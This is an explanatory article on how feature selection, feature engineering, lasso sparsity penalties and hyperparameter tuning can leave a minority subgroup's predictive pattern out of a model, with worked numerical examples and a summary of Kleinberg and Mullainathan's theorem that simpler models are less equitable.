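# How feature selection, feature engineering and sparsity tuning leave subgroup patterns out of a model

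## How features are chosen and how a subgroup's pattern can be left out

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that estimates something unknown about a person from facts on record. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay a loan, and courts use them to predict who will reoffend. Each input to the rule, such as a person's age or number of late payments, is called a feature. Builders seldom use every recorded fact in its original form. They choose some features and discard others, which is feature selection. They turn raw entries into usable ones by encoding, grouping, scaling, combining or compressing them, which is feature engineering. They also limit how complicated the fitted rule can become.

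Most builders judge these choices by average error, which weights each group by its size. A subgroup is any part of the population, often one that shares a sensitive attribute, meaning a trait such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. A feature may predict the outcome well inside a subgroup. Outside it, the same feature may predict nothing or have the opposite relationship with the outcome. A pooled model, which uses the same coefficients for everyone, can miss the subgroup's pattern and make worse predictions for its members while still having a very low average error.

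### From census records to a fitted model

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, listed the decisions a model builder makes on one real dataset. The records come from a US census survey and cover people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year. The model predicts whether a person has public health insurance, such as Medicare or Medicaid.

The builder first chooses which features and records to use. They may include every feature or leave out race, sex or both, as the law sometimes requires. Some analysts also drop the records of small racial groups from the training data, for privacy or convenience. Keeping only the two largest groups removes 27% of the records, so the model can't learn patterns found only in the other groups.

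The next step is feature engineering. The builder can keep age in years, sort it into ten-year bins, or divide it into three or four classes of equal size. The options for income are the same, but with $10,000 bins, which leave about three categories in this dataset. Suppose public coverage drops sharply at $14,000 in one group but declines evenly as income rises in other groups. After binning, people with incomes of $11,000 and $19,000 have the same value, and no later step can recover the drop from that feature. The builder also has to turn categories into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Ordinal encoding replaces ordered categories with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which in a linear model forces every step up the scale to have the same effect.

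Then the builder picks a type of model and its settings. Simson and colleagues tried logistic regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and the elastic net, a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A builder would normally tune the strength of that penalty, written lambda, but Simson and colleagues left it at the software's default, which is also a choice. The last two decisions are how to divide the records into a training set and a test set, and what score a person needs for a positive prediction. Combining the options for all nine decisions gave 61,440 different pipelines for a single prediction task.

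### Bright students in finance and in mathematics

The standard illustration of a lost subgroup pattern comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a hypothetical minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. Dwork retold the example with mathematics and finance in a Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016). A quick rule for finding smart students would be to look for finance students, and it would be fairly accurate overall because the majority is so much larger. But the rule would be unfair to the minority, and less useful than one that treats minority mathematics students like majority finance students.

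*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) restates the example as two features, one for studying finance and one for studying mathematics, each predictive in only one of the groups. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 900 majority and 100 minority students, and half of each group is bright.

- In the majority, 405 of the 450 bright students study finance, and so do 45 of the others. Sixty students take mathematics, 30 of them bright, so mathematics carries no information there.
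- In the minority, 45 of the 50 bright students take mathematics and 5 take finance. Among the other 50, 45 take finance and 5 take mathematics.

The rule "pick finance students" misclassifies 10% of the majority, 90% of the minority and 18% of everyone. Adding the missing feature changes the rule to "pick finance or mathematics students". The majority's error stays at 10%, and the minority's falls to 50%, because the rule now picks all 100 minority students, bright or not. To reach 10% in both groups, the rule must also use group membership, picking finance students in the majority and mathematics students in the minority. In a regression, the builder can do this with interaction terms, which multiply a feature by a group indicator so that the feature can have a different effect in that group. A model can therefore miss a subgroup's pattern even when it includes the relevant feature, if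 it has to give that feature the same effect in every group.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three reasons to select features: better predictions, faster and cheaper models, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. It groups the methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

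A filter works before any model exists. In its commonest form it scores each feature alone, ranks the scores and keeps the top of the list. A typical score is the Pearson correlation between feature and outcome, which is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. If two groups have the same averages and spreads, and the minority is a share p of the population, the pooled correlation is simply a weighted average:

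r(pooled) = (1 − p) × r(majority) + p × r(minority)

For the finance feature, that gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.64. The mathematics feature has a pooled correlation of about 0.13, calculated directly from the invented figures, although its correlation within the minority is 0.8, the same as finance's in the majority. A filter will rank it below any feature with a correlation of only 0.2 in both groups.

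Guyon and Elisseeff warn that a feature with no value by itself can be valuable when combined with others. In one of their examples, four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square, with one class on each diagonal. Neither coordinate alone separates the classes at all, but the two together separate them easily. If one coordinate is group membership and the other is an ordinary feature, this becomes a subgroup pattern in which the feature's effect reverses from one group to the other. A filter that scores features one at a time gives both a score of zero. Where features may depend on each other, Guyon and Elisseeff advise adding products of features, known as interaction terms, to the list of candidates.

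A wrapper scores whole subsets of features by fitting the model on each subset it tries and measuring how well the model predicts. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so builders search greedily, either adding the most helpful feature at each step (forward selection) or starting with all of them and removing the least helpful (backward elimination). A wrapper could keep the mathematics feature, since adding it cuts the overall error from 18% to 14%. But the score is still an average. Suppose one candidate feature would cut the error of a 5% subgroup from 30% to 10%, and another would cut everyone else's error from 10% to 8.9%. The first would lower the overall error by 1.00 percentage point and the second by 1.045, so a wrapper with room for one more feature would choose the second.

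Embedded methods select while they fit. A decision tree does so whenever it picks a feature to split on. The lasso, a form of linear regression, does it through a sparsity penalty, a cost that pushes coefficients to exactly zero. It chooses the coefficients b to minimise

(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors) + lambda × (sum of |b|)

where n is the number of records. A feature whose pooled association with the outcome falls below a threshold set by lambda drops out altogether. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that embedded methods can be more efficient than wrappers, because they need not refit the model from scratch for every subset or hold back part of the data to score it.

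### Cross-validation

Lambda is a hyperparameter, a setting that the builder fixes before fitting the model. Tree depth and minimum leaf size are also hyperparameters. If every leaf must contain at least 100 people, a tree cannot isolate a subgroup of 60. Builders usually choose these settings by cross-validation. For example, the builder might divide 1,000 records into five parts of 200. For each candidate value of lambda, the builder fits the model on four parts and measures its error on the fifth, repeats this until every part has served once as the test, and averages the five errors. The builder then refits the model on all 1,000 records, using the value with the lowest average error.

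Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of the records. With a strong penalty, the error rate is 10% for the majority and 30% for the subgroup. With a weak penalty, the rates are 11% and 20%, because the model fits some noise along with the subgroup's pattern. The overall error rate is 11.0% with the strong penalty and 11.45% with the weak one, so cross-validation selects the strong penalty. This choice lowers the majority's error rate by one point and raises the subgroup's by ten. Checking the subgroup separately will not give a clear answer, because each cross-validation fold contains only about ten of its members and one extra mistake raises their error rate in that fold by ten points.

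### Measuring the difference between groups

The error gap is the difference in prediction error between groups. The selection-rate gap is the difference in how often groups get the favourable prediction. Dwork and colleagues say a classifier has statistical parity when this gap is zero or close to it. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a positive outcome for whom the model predicts one. When there are many groups, researchers often report worst-group performance, which is the model's performance on the group where it does worst.

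These measures can give conflicting results for the same people. The table compares three rules on the 1,000 students above. Each pair lists the majority's figure first, and the gaps are absolute differences in percentage points.

| Rule | Selected | Wrong | Bright students found | Selection-rate gap | Error gap | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance students only | 50% / 50% | 10% / 90% | 90% / 10% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
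| Errs by over-selecting the majority and missing bright minority students | 60% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 100% / 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Finds bright students equally well, but also selects half of the other minority students | 50% / 70% | 10% / 30% | 90% / 90% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Dwork and colleagues devised the finance example to show that a rule can achieve perfect statistical parity while choosing almost entirely the wrong minority students. Equal error rates don't guarantee fair treatment either. In the second row, the mistakes all help people in the majority and hurt people in the minority.

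Simson and colleagues used the equalized odds difference, a stricter relative of EOD that takes the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The third rule scores 40 points on this measure. Across their 61,440 pipelines, it covered its full range from 0 to 1 and was only weakly correlated with accuracy. Feature choices explained little of this variation. The method of splitting the data accounted for 37.5% of it, and the interaction between that method and the cutoff for another 31%. Excluding features and binning income appeared only in interactions that accounted for less than 1% each. This is weaker evidence against the importance of features than it appears, because the only features they excluded were race and sex. They also measured the largest gap between any two of nine racial categories, and the smallest category holds about 0.01% of the records, so a handful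 of people could determine the score. When they held the models fixed and varied only the method of evaluation, the score changed by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models, so a fairness score is hard to interpret without knowing which groups it compares.

### A pattern left out, a feature kept in

Hardt (2014) generalised the problem in the essay *How big data is unfair*. A feature that correlates positively with the outcome in the general population may correlate negatively in a minority group. Hardt's example is distinguishing real user names from fake ones on a social network. Among white Americans, a rare name is a typical sign of a fake profile, but in some ethnic groups real names are far more diverse. A classifier with 5% error overall could have 50% error on ethnic names and none on the rest, if ethnic names make up a tenth of the total.

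Hardt also recognized that training separate models is not an easy fix. It requires the builder to record and act on a protected attribute, minorities overlap and have unclear boundaries, and learning an arbitrary combination of two linear rules is computationally much harder than learning one. This last problem matters mainly when group membership is unrecorded, since a builder who knows it can fit the two rules separately. Scarce data is harder to overcome, because there are always fewer examples of a minority. Where two groups follow the same pattern, pooling their data can help both.

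Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, examined the question in law, where disparate impact means a practice that burdens a protected group more heavily, regardless of intent. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, had already summarised the argument for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a model with only that coarse feature will overlook capable people among them more often. More detailed data would reveal them, but employers can learn something from a credential for free, and the detail needed for equally accurate judgements may be too expensive for most of them to pursue. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether that expense justifies assessing some groups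 less accurately.

Their testimony divides the ways a model can discriminate into those where it is "not good enough" and those where it is "too good". The university example belongs to the first group, because the model lacks a useful pattern and predicts badly for the subgroup. For the second, they cite Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit. Evolv found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors, but removed it because residential segregation makes distance a proxy for race (a proxy is a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute). The objection was to relying on this proxy, even though the prediction was accurate.

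These complaints can call for opposite remedies. Capturing a missing pattern requires more features, finer ones, or interaction terms that use group membership openly, while the remedy for a suspect feature is to remove it. Withholding race may answer the objection to its use but also prevent the model from learning that mathematics predicts the outcome differently for the minority. Adding detailed records to find overlooked applicants may bring in new proxies.

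Chang and colleagues tried both remedies on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from one Florida county, with a model that predicts reoffending within two years. The number of prior offences weighed much more heavily in predictions for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African-American men, about 9% of the training data. Training a separate model for that subgroup raised its accuracy by 7% and cut its false positive rate by 7.5%. Removing the number of prior offences from the model for everyone reduced the disparity moderately but made predictions noticeably worse. The separate model was the more accurate remedy, but this is one subgroup in one dataset, and the remedy sorts defendants partly by race and sex. Chang and colleagues add that differences in policing may have distorted the count of prior offences or the record of reoffending itself. If so, some of the accuracy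 gain comes from better predicting whom the police arrest, rather than who reoffends.

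## Why a sparsity penalty drops features that matter only to a minority

The lasso drops any feature whose association with the outcome across the whole population is too weak to overcome the penalty lambda. A pattern that holds for a tenth of the population adds only a tenth of its strength to that association. Under simplifying assumptions, a short calculation shows exactly when the lasso drops the feature and how much worse the model then does for the people whose outcomes depend on it.

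### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a share p of the population belongs to a minority, group B, and everyone else to group A. The outcome y rises with a feature x at a rate bA in the majority and bB in the minority, plus random noise. Assume that x has a mean of zero and a variance of one in both groups, and no correlation with any other feature. The lasso's objective, half the average squared error plus lambda times the sum of the absolute coefficients, then splits into a separate problem for each coefficient. Differentiating the squared-error part with respect to x's coefficient b gives b − c, where c is the average of x × y over the records. In a large sample,

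c = (1 − p) × bA + p × bB

The penalty adds lambda to the derivative when b is positive and subtracts it when b is negative. If c is greater than lambda, the derivative is zero at b = c − lambda. If c lies between −lambda and lambda, any move away from b = 0 raises the penalty by more than it lowers the squared error, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives the general form of this solution, which statisticians call soft thresholding.

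A feature that matters only in the minority has bA = 0, so it stays in the model only if p × |bB| exceeds lambda. When p is 0.1 and lambda is 0.25, its effect in the minority must exceed 2.5. A feature that matters only in the majority needs an effect of about 0.28.

If bB is 2 and the noise variance is 1, then c is 0.2 and the lasso drops the feature. Predictions for the minority then omit the 2x term, which adds 4 to their mean squared error. This brings it to 5, compared with 1 for a model with the right slope for them. The majority's error is 1, and the overall average is 1.4.

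The penalty drops the feature because its average effect is small, even though there is strong evidence that the effect exists. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 100 minority members alone would give an estimated slope of about 2, with a standard error of about 0.1. Even the pooled slope of 0.2 is more than four standard errors from zero.

Putting the feature back into the pooled model helps little. With no shrinkage, its coefficient is 0.2 for everyone, which is too large for the majority and a tenth of what the minority needs. The majority's error rises to 1.04, the minority's falls to 4.24, and the average falls from 1.40 to 1.36. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a 2026 review, warns that optimising average prediction alone can conceal errors for a small subgroup. Here, including the feature in a pooled model lowers the average error by at most 0.04, although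 the minority's avoidable error is 4.

### When opposite effects cancel

If the feature has opposite effects in the two groups, c can be zero even when both effects are strong. For example, if the groups are of equal size and have slopes of 1 and −1, the lasso drops the feature at any positive lambda, and both groups have an error of 2 instead of 1.

The two groups' effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but the lasso drops the feature whenever c is smaller than lambda. With a 10% minority whose slope is −2 and a lambda of 0.25, it drops the feature for any majority slope between about −0.06 and 0.5, so the majority can lose a useful feature too.

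Effects with the same sign reinforce each other. *The Anatomy of Commodity Risk* (2026) points out that a pooled lasso may still select features well when its assumption of equal coefficients is false, particularly if the individual coefficients aren't centred on zero. For example, slopes of 0.5 in the majority and 2 in the minority give a c of 0.65, which easily clears the threshold. But shrinkage reduces the coefficient to 0.4, well below the minority's slope, so the minority's error is still 3.56 even though the lasso selected the right feature.

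### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, showed that an "irrepresentable condition" is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select exactly the right features, with the right signs, as the sample grows. Checking it involves regressing each irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, multiplying each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's true effect, and adding up the results. Each total must lie strictly between −1 and 1. If the features are uncorrelated, every total is zero, so the condition holds.

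This is less reassuring for a minority than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that one set of coefficients is true for everyone. In a mixed population, the coefficient that a pooled lasso recovers is c. If c is 0.2, a lambda that shrinks as records accumulate will eventually let the feature in, but the minority's error will settle at 4.24. If the two groups' effects cancel, the correct pooled coefficient is zero, and a lasso that selects perfectly by this standard will leave the feature out. (The theorem also assumes noise unrelated to the features, which a mixture of slopes violates, but the threshold calculation gives the same result directly.)

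When the number of features grows with the sample, Zhao and Yu also require that the smallest true coefficient not shrink as fast as one over the square root of the number of records. The pooled coefficient of a minority-only feature is p × bB, so it may fail this condition if the group's share falls as the dataset grows.

Correlation between features makes the lasso's selections harder to predict. In one of Zhao and Yu's simulations, two features affect the outcome, with coefficients of 2 and 3. A third has no effect but equals two-thirds of each plus some noise. Their condition for correct selection adds these two weights, giving each the sign of its feature's coefficient, and requires the total to be between −1 and 1. Here the total is 4/3, so the condition fails, and with 1,000 records the lasso picks the irrelevant feature first and never removes it. Changing the first coefficient to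 −2 brings the total to zero, and the lasso can then select correctly. Zhao and Yu also generated random correlation patterns among 32 features. The condition held in 83% of them when four features mattered, but in only 1.3% when sixteen did.

In real data, p × |bB| is only a guide to the threshold, because other features may carry part of the minority's signal and the groups may differ in their averages or spreads, which also changes c. The derivation proves that a lasso can drop a strong, well-evidenced minority pattern even when it works as designed. Experiments and field data are needed to show how often real subgroups have slopes this different and how heavy a penalty builders use in practice.

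### Tuning and the one-standard-error rule

So far lambda has been fixed at 0.25. Model builders usually choose it by cross-validation. The documentation for glmnet, an R package for fitting the lasso, describes this as perhaps the simplest and most widely used method, and it is the default in Stata's *lasso* command.

If x is the only feature, the average error is 1.36 + lambda² while lambda is below 0.2, and 1.40 above that. Choosing the lambda with the lowest error would therefore keep the feature, given enough data. But many builders prefer a simpler model when the difference in error is small. Under the one-standard-error rule, they take the simplest model whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. glmnet reports the largest lambda that meets this test as "lambda.1se", and Stata offers the rule as an option.

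With 1,000 people and normally distributed x and noise, the standard error of the average squared error is about 0.08 with the feature and 0.09 without it. The feature's benefit of 0.04 is about half of either standard error, so the rule discards the feature.

Strong features elsewhere in the model can prevent this, because raising lambda shrinks their coefficients too. With two strong features, lambda can rise only to about 0.16 before the average error increases by one standard error. The minority's feature survives, but its coefficient is only 0.04 and the minority's error is still about 4.9. This protection disappears with the "relax" option described in the glmnet manual, *Lasso and Elastic-Net Regularized Generalized Linear Models* (Friedman, Hastie and colleagues, 2026), which refits each set of selected features without a penalty. The strong features' coefficients are then no longer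 shrunk, so the choice is again between 1.36 and 1.40, and the rule drops the minority's feature.

The usual standard error overstates the uncertainty in this comparison because both models make predictions for the same people, so most of the random variation in their errors is shared. If the builder subtracts one model's squared error from the other's for each person, the average difference is still 0.04, but its standard error is only about 0.018. The improvement is then more than twice its standard error, so the builder keeps the feature.

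*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) also found, in simulations, that the rule's estimate of the standard error could be 50–100% too high or too low. The rule usually did better than ordinary cross-validation at picking out the true features in sparse problems, but often did worse at prediction. Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cross validation for model selection*, still recommend a modified version to ecologists to guard against overfitting, which they define as including spurious predictors. That definition works well when a feature is either spurious for everyone or real for everyone, but in the worked example x is spurious for 90% of people and essential for the rest.

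Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2021) proved in *On cross-validated Lasso in high dimensions* that a lasso tuned by ordinary cross-validation converges at nearly optimal rates. But their bound on prediction error covers the sample as a whole, not each group in it.

### Adding an interaction term

In the worked example, the interaction term is a column equal to x for minority members and zero for everyone else. It lets the model use a slope of 2 for the minority and 0 for the majority. This could cut the average error from 1.4 to as low as 1, ten times the reduction possible with the pooled coefficient.

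The penalty also applies to the interaction column, and whether the lasso keeps that column depends on its scale. Since 90% of the column's entries are zero, its variance is p, or 0.1. Without rescaling, its average product with the outcome is p × bB = 0.2. This is below 0.25, the same threshold as for the original feature, so the lasso drops the interaction as well. Standardising the column divides it by the square root of p, which raises its association with the outcome to sqrt(p) × bB = 0.63. The lasso then keeps the interaction, and the minority's slope after shrinkage is 1.21.

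| Model | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dropped, or interaction added without standardising (lambda = 0.25) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.40 |
| Pooled coefficient, no shrinkage | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 |
| Standardised interaction (lambda = 0.25) | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| Interaction, no shrinkage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A software default can therefore determine whether the model includes the minority's pattern. Larsson and Wallin note that many packages, including glmnet, standardise by default, while the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, recommends leaving binary features unscaled when the data is mostly zeros. Standardising doesn't help every group. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data, sqrt(p) × 2 is 0.2, and the lasso drops the interaction again.

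Larsson and Wallin found the same problem with any binary feature that is nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, such as a one-hot column for a rare category. They simulated 500 records with 1,000 features, 20 of which had the same true effect but ranged from evenly split to 99% ones. Without scaling, the lasso gave the most lopsided of the 20 a coefficient of zero every time. On real data, they compared standardising each column with dividing it by its largest absolute value. In a dataset of chemical compounds called triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other method.

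They also tested interactions between a binary and a continuous feature, using 1,000 records and a penalty equivalent to a lambda of 0.25 in the notation used here. When the interaction column was standardised, the lasso selected the correct model only if the binary feature was close to evenly split. They recommend dividing the column by the standard deviation of the continuous feature times the *variance* of the binary one, so that the threshold no longer depends on group size.

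But variance scaling also magnifies the noise in small groups. Suppose a binary feature has no effect, there are 1,000 records, lambda is 0.25 and the noise variance is 1. Larsson and Wallin's formula gives a 2% chance that the lasso will select the feature if 10% of its entries are ones, and a 43% chance if 1% are. Protecting very small groups this way therefore means accepting many false patterns. One alternative is to set a separate penalty for each group, as Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024) propose in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*.

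Some statisticians would never consider the interaction. *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) describes a well-established practice of allowing an interaction only if both of its main effects, the two original features, are also in the model. A weaker version requires only one of them. In the worked example, the model would include neither, because the pooled effect of x is below the threshold and group membership by itself predicts nothing, since both groups have the same average outcome. Even the weaker rule, applied strictly, therefore excludes an interaction that would remove most of the minority's avoidable error.

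Bien and colleagues defend the practice partly on grounds of statistical power, arguing that it makes sense to look first at large main effects because they are more likely to come with appreciable interactions. This is reasonable with hundreds of candidates, but it works against patterns found only in a minority, whose main effects are necessarily small. The method Bien and colleagues propose is less strict, since it can add a main effect to support a strong interaction, though this increases the penalty.

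An interaction also requires the builder to know who belongs to the group. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) tests the "attention lasso", which doesn't need this information and instead gives similar records more weight when fitting the model. In one simulation, four features predict the outcome for 80% of records and four different ones for the other 20%. On varied data of this kind, the attention lasso matched or outperformed the ordinary lasso. But the simulation makes the minority fairly easy to find by shifting its values on all eight features.

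### Filters and trees

A filter that ranks features by pooled correlation would undervalue x, as it did the mathematics feature. The pooled correlation of x is about 0.17, so any feature with a slope of 0.21 in both groups would rank higher. Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025) observe in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* that feature-selection methods generally focus on a single population. A filter based on statistical significance would keep x here, since its pooled effect is more than four standard errors from zero, but it would miss effects that cancel when the groups are pooled.

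Decision trees can find interactions without the builder adding them, because a tree can split on group membership and then on x within the group. For the 100 minority members, a split at the middle value of x would cut their error from 5 to about 2.5 and the average error by 0.25. But it would create two leaves of 50 people. If the builder has set a minimum leaf size of 60, the tree can't make this split or any other within the group, since the smaller side of a split of 100 people never has more than 50. Splitting on x first doesn't help, because about 50 minority members end up on each side, and separating them from the majority would again need a leaf of about 50.

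Early stopping can have the same effect. Most tree algorithms choose one split at a time. Splitting the population by group doesn't reduce the average error at first, because the groups have equal average outcomes, and splitting everyone on x reduces it by only about 0.025. If the builder sets the algorithm to stop when no split reduces the error by at least 0.05, it will never reach the combination of splits that reduces it by 0.25. Growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards avoids this, because the builder can judge the splits together. The one-standard-error rule, originally a way of choosing the size of a tree, would keep both splits here because 0.25 is well above the standard error.

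### Small groups also produce false patterns

Pruning is still useful because chance patterns are common in small groups. Suppose that 50 features have no effect in a minority of 100 people, and a builder tests each feature on that group at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 92%, and the largest of the 50 estimated slopes will typically be about 0.25. A separate regression for the minority, with all 50 features and no penalty, would have an error of about 2 on new cases, of which noise accounts for only 1.

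Whether the unpenalised model's error of 2 is worse than the error from dropping every feature depends on the size of the real effect. If one of the 50 features has a slope of 2, dropping it gives an error of 5, which is much worse. But the minority is better off with the pruned model if the slope is 0.5, because ignoring the feature then gives an error of only 1.25. *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that when features are correlated, the lasso is less reliable at finding the true ones and may admit false ones.

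A lambda of 0.25 would be sensible for the minority's data alone, since it is about the size of the largest effect that chance would produce among 50 features. In the pooled model, the same lambda removes any minority-only effect smaller than 2.5. This threshold is ten times higher than the minority's own data would justify, because data from the other 900 people dilute the effect before the penalty is applied.

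A moderate amount of shrinkage may work best. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) studied ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. They found that there may be an optimal penalty for avoiding bias amplification, and that some differences in error between groups remain however many parameters the model has.

*Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization* (2026) models hospital readmissions by giving each feature an overall effect, plus adjustments for broad diagnostic categories and for the narrower groups within them. It deliberately puts heavier penalties on adjustments that rest on fewer patients. When the lasso removes a small group's adjustment, the group's patients still get the effect estimated for the broader category or for everyone. This works well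 if their true slope is close to the shared one. In the worked example the shared slope is at most 0.2, so a minority with a slope of 2 would lose nearly as much of the feature's effect as if the model had dropped the feature.

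## A theorem that simpler models are less equitable

In the lasso example, the minority was harmed because its outcomes followed a different pattern, but leaving out a feature can also hurt a group when the feature has the same effect on everyone. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2019) studies simple models that rank applicants for jobs, loans or college places. It proves that for every such model there is a more complicated one that selects better applicants and also more people from a disadvantaged group. It also proves that simplifying a model can give a decision-maker a new reason to use group membership against that group.

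### Applicants, cells and two goals

Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A true score measures how suitable the applicant is. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with identical features have the same true score whatever their group. Group D is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have the features that bring high scores. Formally, if the list of features x has a higher true score than the list x′, then

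(share of applicants in A with x) / (share in D with x) > (share in A with x′) / (share in D with x′)

The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants must therefore rise with every step up in true score, which is stricter than requiring D to have a lower average score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that both groups include people with every possible combination of features, and that no two sets of applicants have the same average score by coincidence.

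A simplification sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average true score. Each cell fixes the values of some features and lets the others vary, as in "good grades, any essay". Dropping a feature creates such cells, and so does a decision tree, where each leaf is a cell. The simplification is non-trivial if at least one cell contains applicants with different true scores.

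The decision-maker admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards until the places run out, choosing at random within the last cell. Efficiency is the average true score of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one.

Equity in this sense measures who gets the places, so it is closer to the selection-rate gap than to the error gap. It also has no upper target, so a rule that admits only disadvantaged applicants has the highest possible equity, however many suitable applicants from the other group it rejects.

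### A college that stops reading essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate their results with a college that drops the admissions essay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group has 100 applicants and all 200 have the same grades. Sixty advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants wrote strong essays. The true score is 1 for a strong essay and 0 for a weak one. The disadvantage condition holds because the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is higher among strong essays (60 to 30) than among weak ones (40 to 70).

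Suppose the college has 30 places to fill. If it ignores essays, all 200 applicants fall into one cell with a score of 0.45, and it has to hold a lottery. On average, 45% of those admitted would have strong essays and half would be disadvantaged. If the college instead puts the 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays in a cell of their own, with a score of 1, they would fill all the places.

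Now suppose the college doesn't read the essays but considers group membership. The average score is 0.6 in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the disadvantaged group. If the college wants the best essays, it will rank every advantaged applicant above every disadvantaged applicant, including the 30 who wrote strong essays.

The table compares these rules, and two others, when the college has 90 places. Figures for rules that involve a lottery are averages.

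| Rule | Strong essays among the 90 | Disadvantaged applicants among the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, with essays unread | 40.5 | 45 |
| The 30 strong disadvantaged applicants first, then a lottery | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| Advantaged applicants first, with essays unread | 54 | 0 |
| Strongest essays first | 90 | 30 |
| 30 strong disadvantaged, 44 strong advantaged and 16 weak disadvantaged applicants | 74 | 46 |

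Reading everyone's essays and admitting the best 90 gives disadvantaged applicants a third of the places, compared with half under the lottery. So although the theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, the full model may not be that rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give an example in which the most accurate ranking is less equitable than one that uses a single feature.

### Why a better rule always exists

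The easiest case to prove is a model that puts everyone in one cell. Both groups include people with every combination of features, so some applicants in the disadvantaged group, D, have the highest true score. Moving them to a new cell ranked first raises efficiency, because their score is above average, and raises equity, because they all belong to D.

In a model with several cells, a cell that mixes different true scores and ignores group membership contains the same lists of features for both groups, so its best applicants include members of D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan move a randomly chosen fraction of these members of D into a new cell ranked ahead of the old one. If the fraction is small enough, the old cell's average barely falls, and the cell keeps its place in the ranking.

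The proof is harder when every cell with mixed scores contains only one group. Moving a strong disadvantaged applicant forward might then only take that person past other disadvantaged applicants, which wouldn't raise equity. But the disadvantage condition implies that, for at least one list of features, the model scores advantaged applicants above disadvantaged ones with the same features. The improved rule moves a few of those disadvantaged applicants up, a few of the advantaged ones down, or some of both into a shared cell in between. The choice depends on how their true score compares with the two scores the model gave them.

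For a slightly broader class of models, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found cases where every improved rule must use chance. Such a rule treats some applicants differently even though they have the same features and belong to the same group, which a college might find hard to defend.

### How hiding a feature makes group membership useful

Group membership adds nothing to the prediction when the decision-maker knows every feature, but it becomes informative once a cell mixes people with different true scores. Under the disadvantage condition, the advantaged people in that cell have a higher average score than the disadvantaged people. Splitting the cell by group therefore moves the advantaged people up the ranking and the disadvantaged people down, which raises efficiency and lowers equity. Economists described a special case in the 1970s, in which employers use race as a stand-in for qualities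 they can't observe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the argument to any non-trivial simplification that ignores group membership. They suggest that it may explain why racial gaps in hiring callbacks widened under ban-the-box laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records.

Group membership can be a better predictor than any single skill. Suppose applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three skills. Each advantaged applicant has a 90% chance of having each skill, each disadvantaged applicant has a 10% chance, and the skills are independent. The groups are the same size, and there are places for half of all applicants. If the decision-maker selects people using any one skill, 91.0% of those admitted will be qualified. Selecting by group alone raises this to 97.2% and admits nobody from the disadvantaged group. A feature-selection method that can keep only one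 feature, and considers only accuracy, will therefore keep group membership, even though whether a person is qualified depends only on their skills.

A lower average score for the disadvantaged group doesn't guarantee this result. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, the average true score is 0.182 in the advantaged group and 0.174 in the disadvantaged group. But the disadvantaged group has the higher average both among people who have the more important of two features (0.825 compared with 0.72) and among people who don't (0.05 compared with 0.047). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once each group is divided in the same way. If a decision-maker hides the less important feature and adds group membership, the disadvantaged group benefits.

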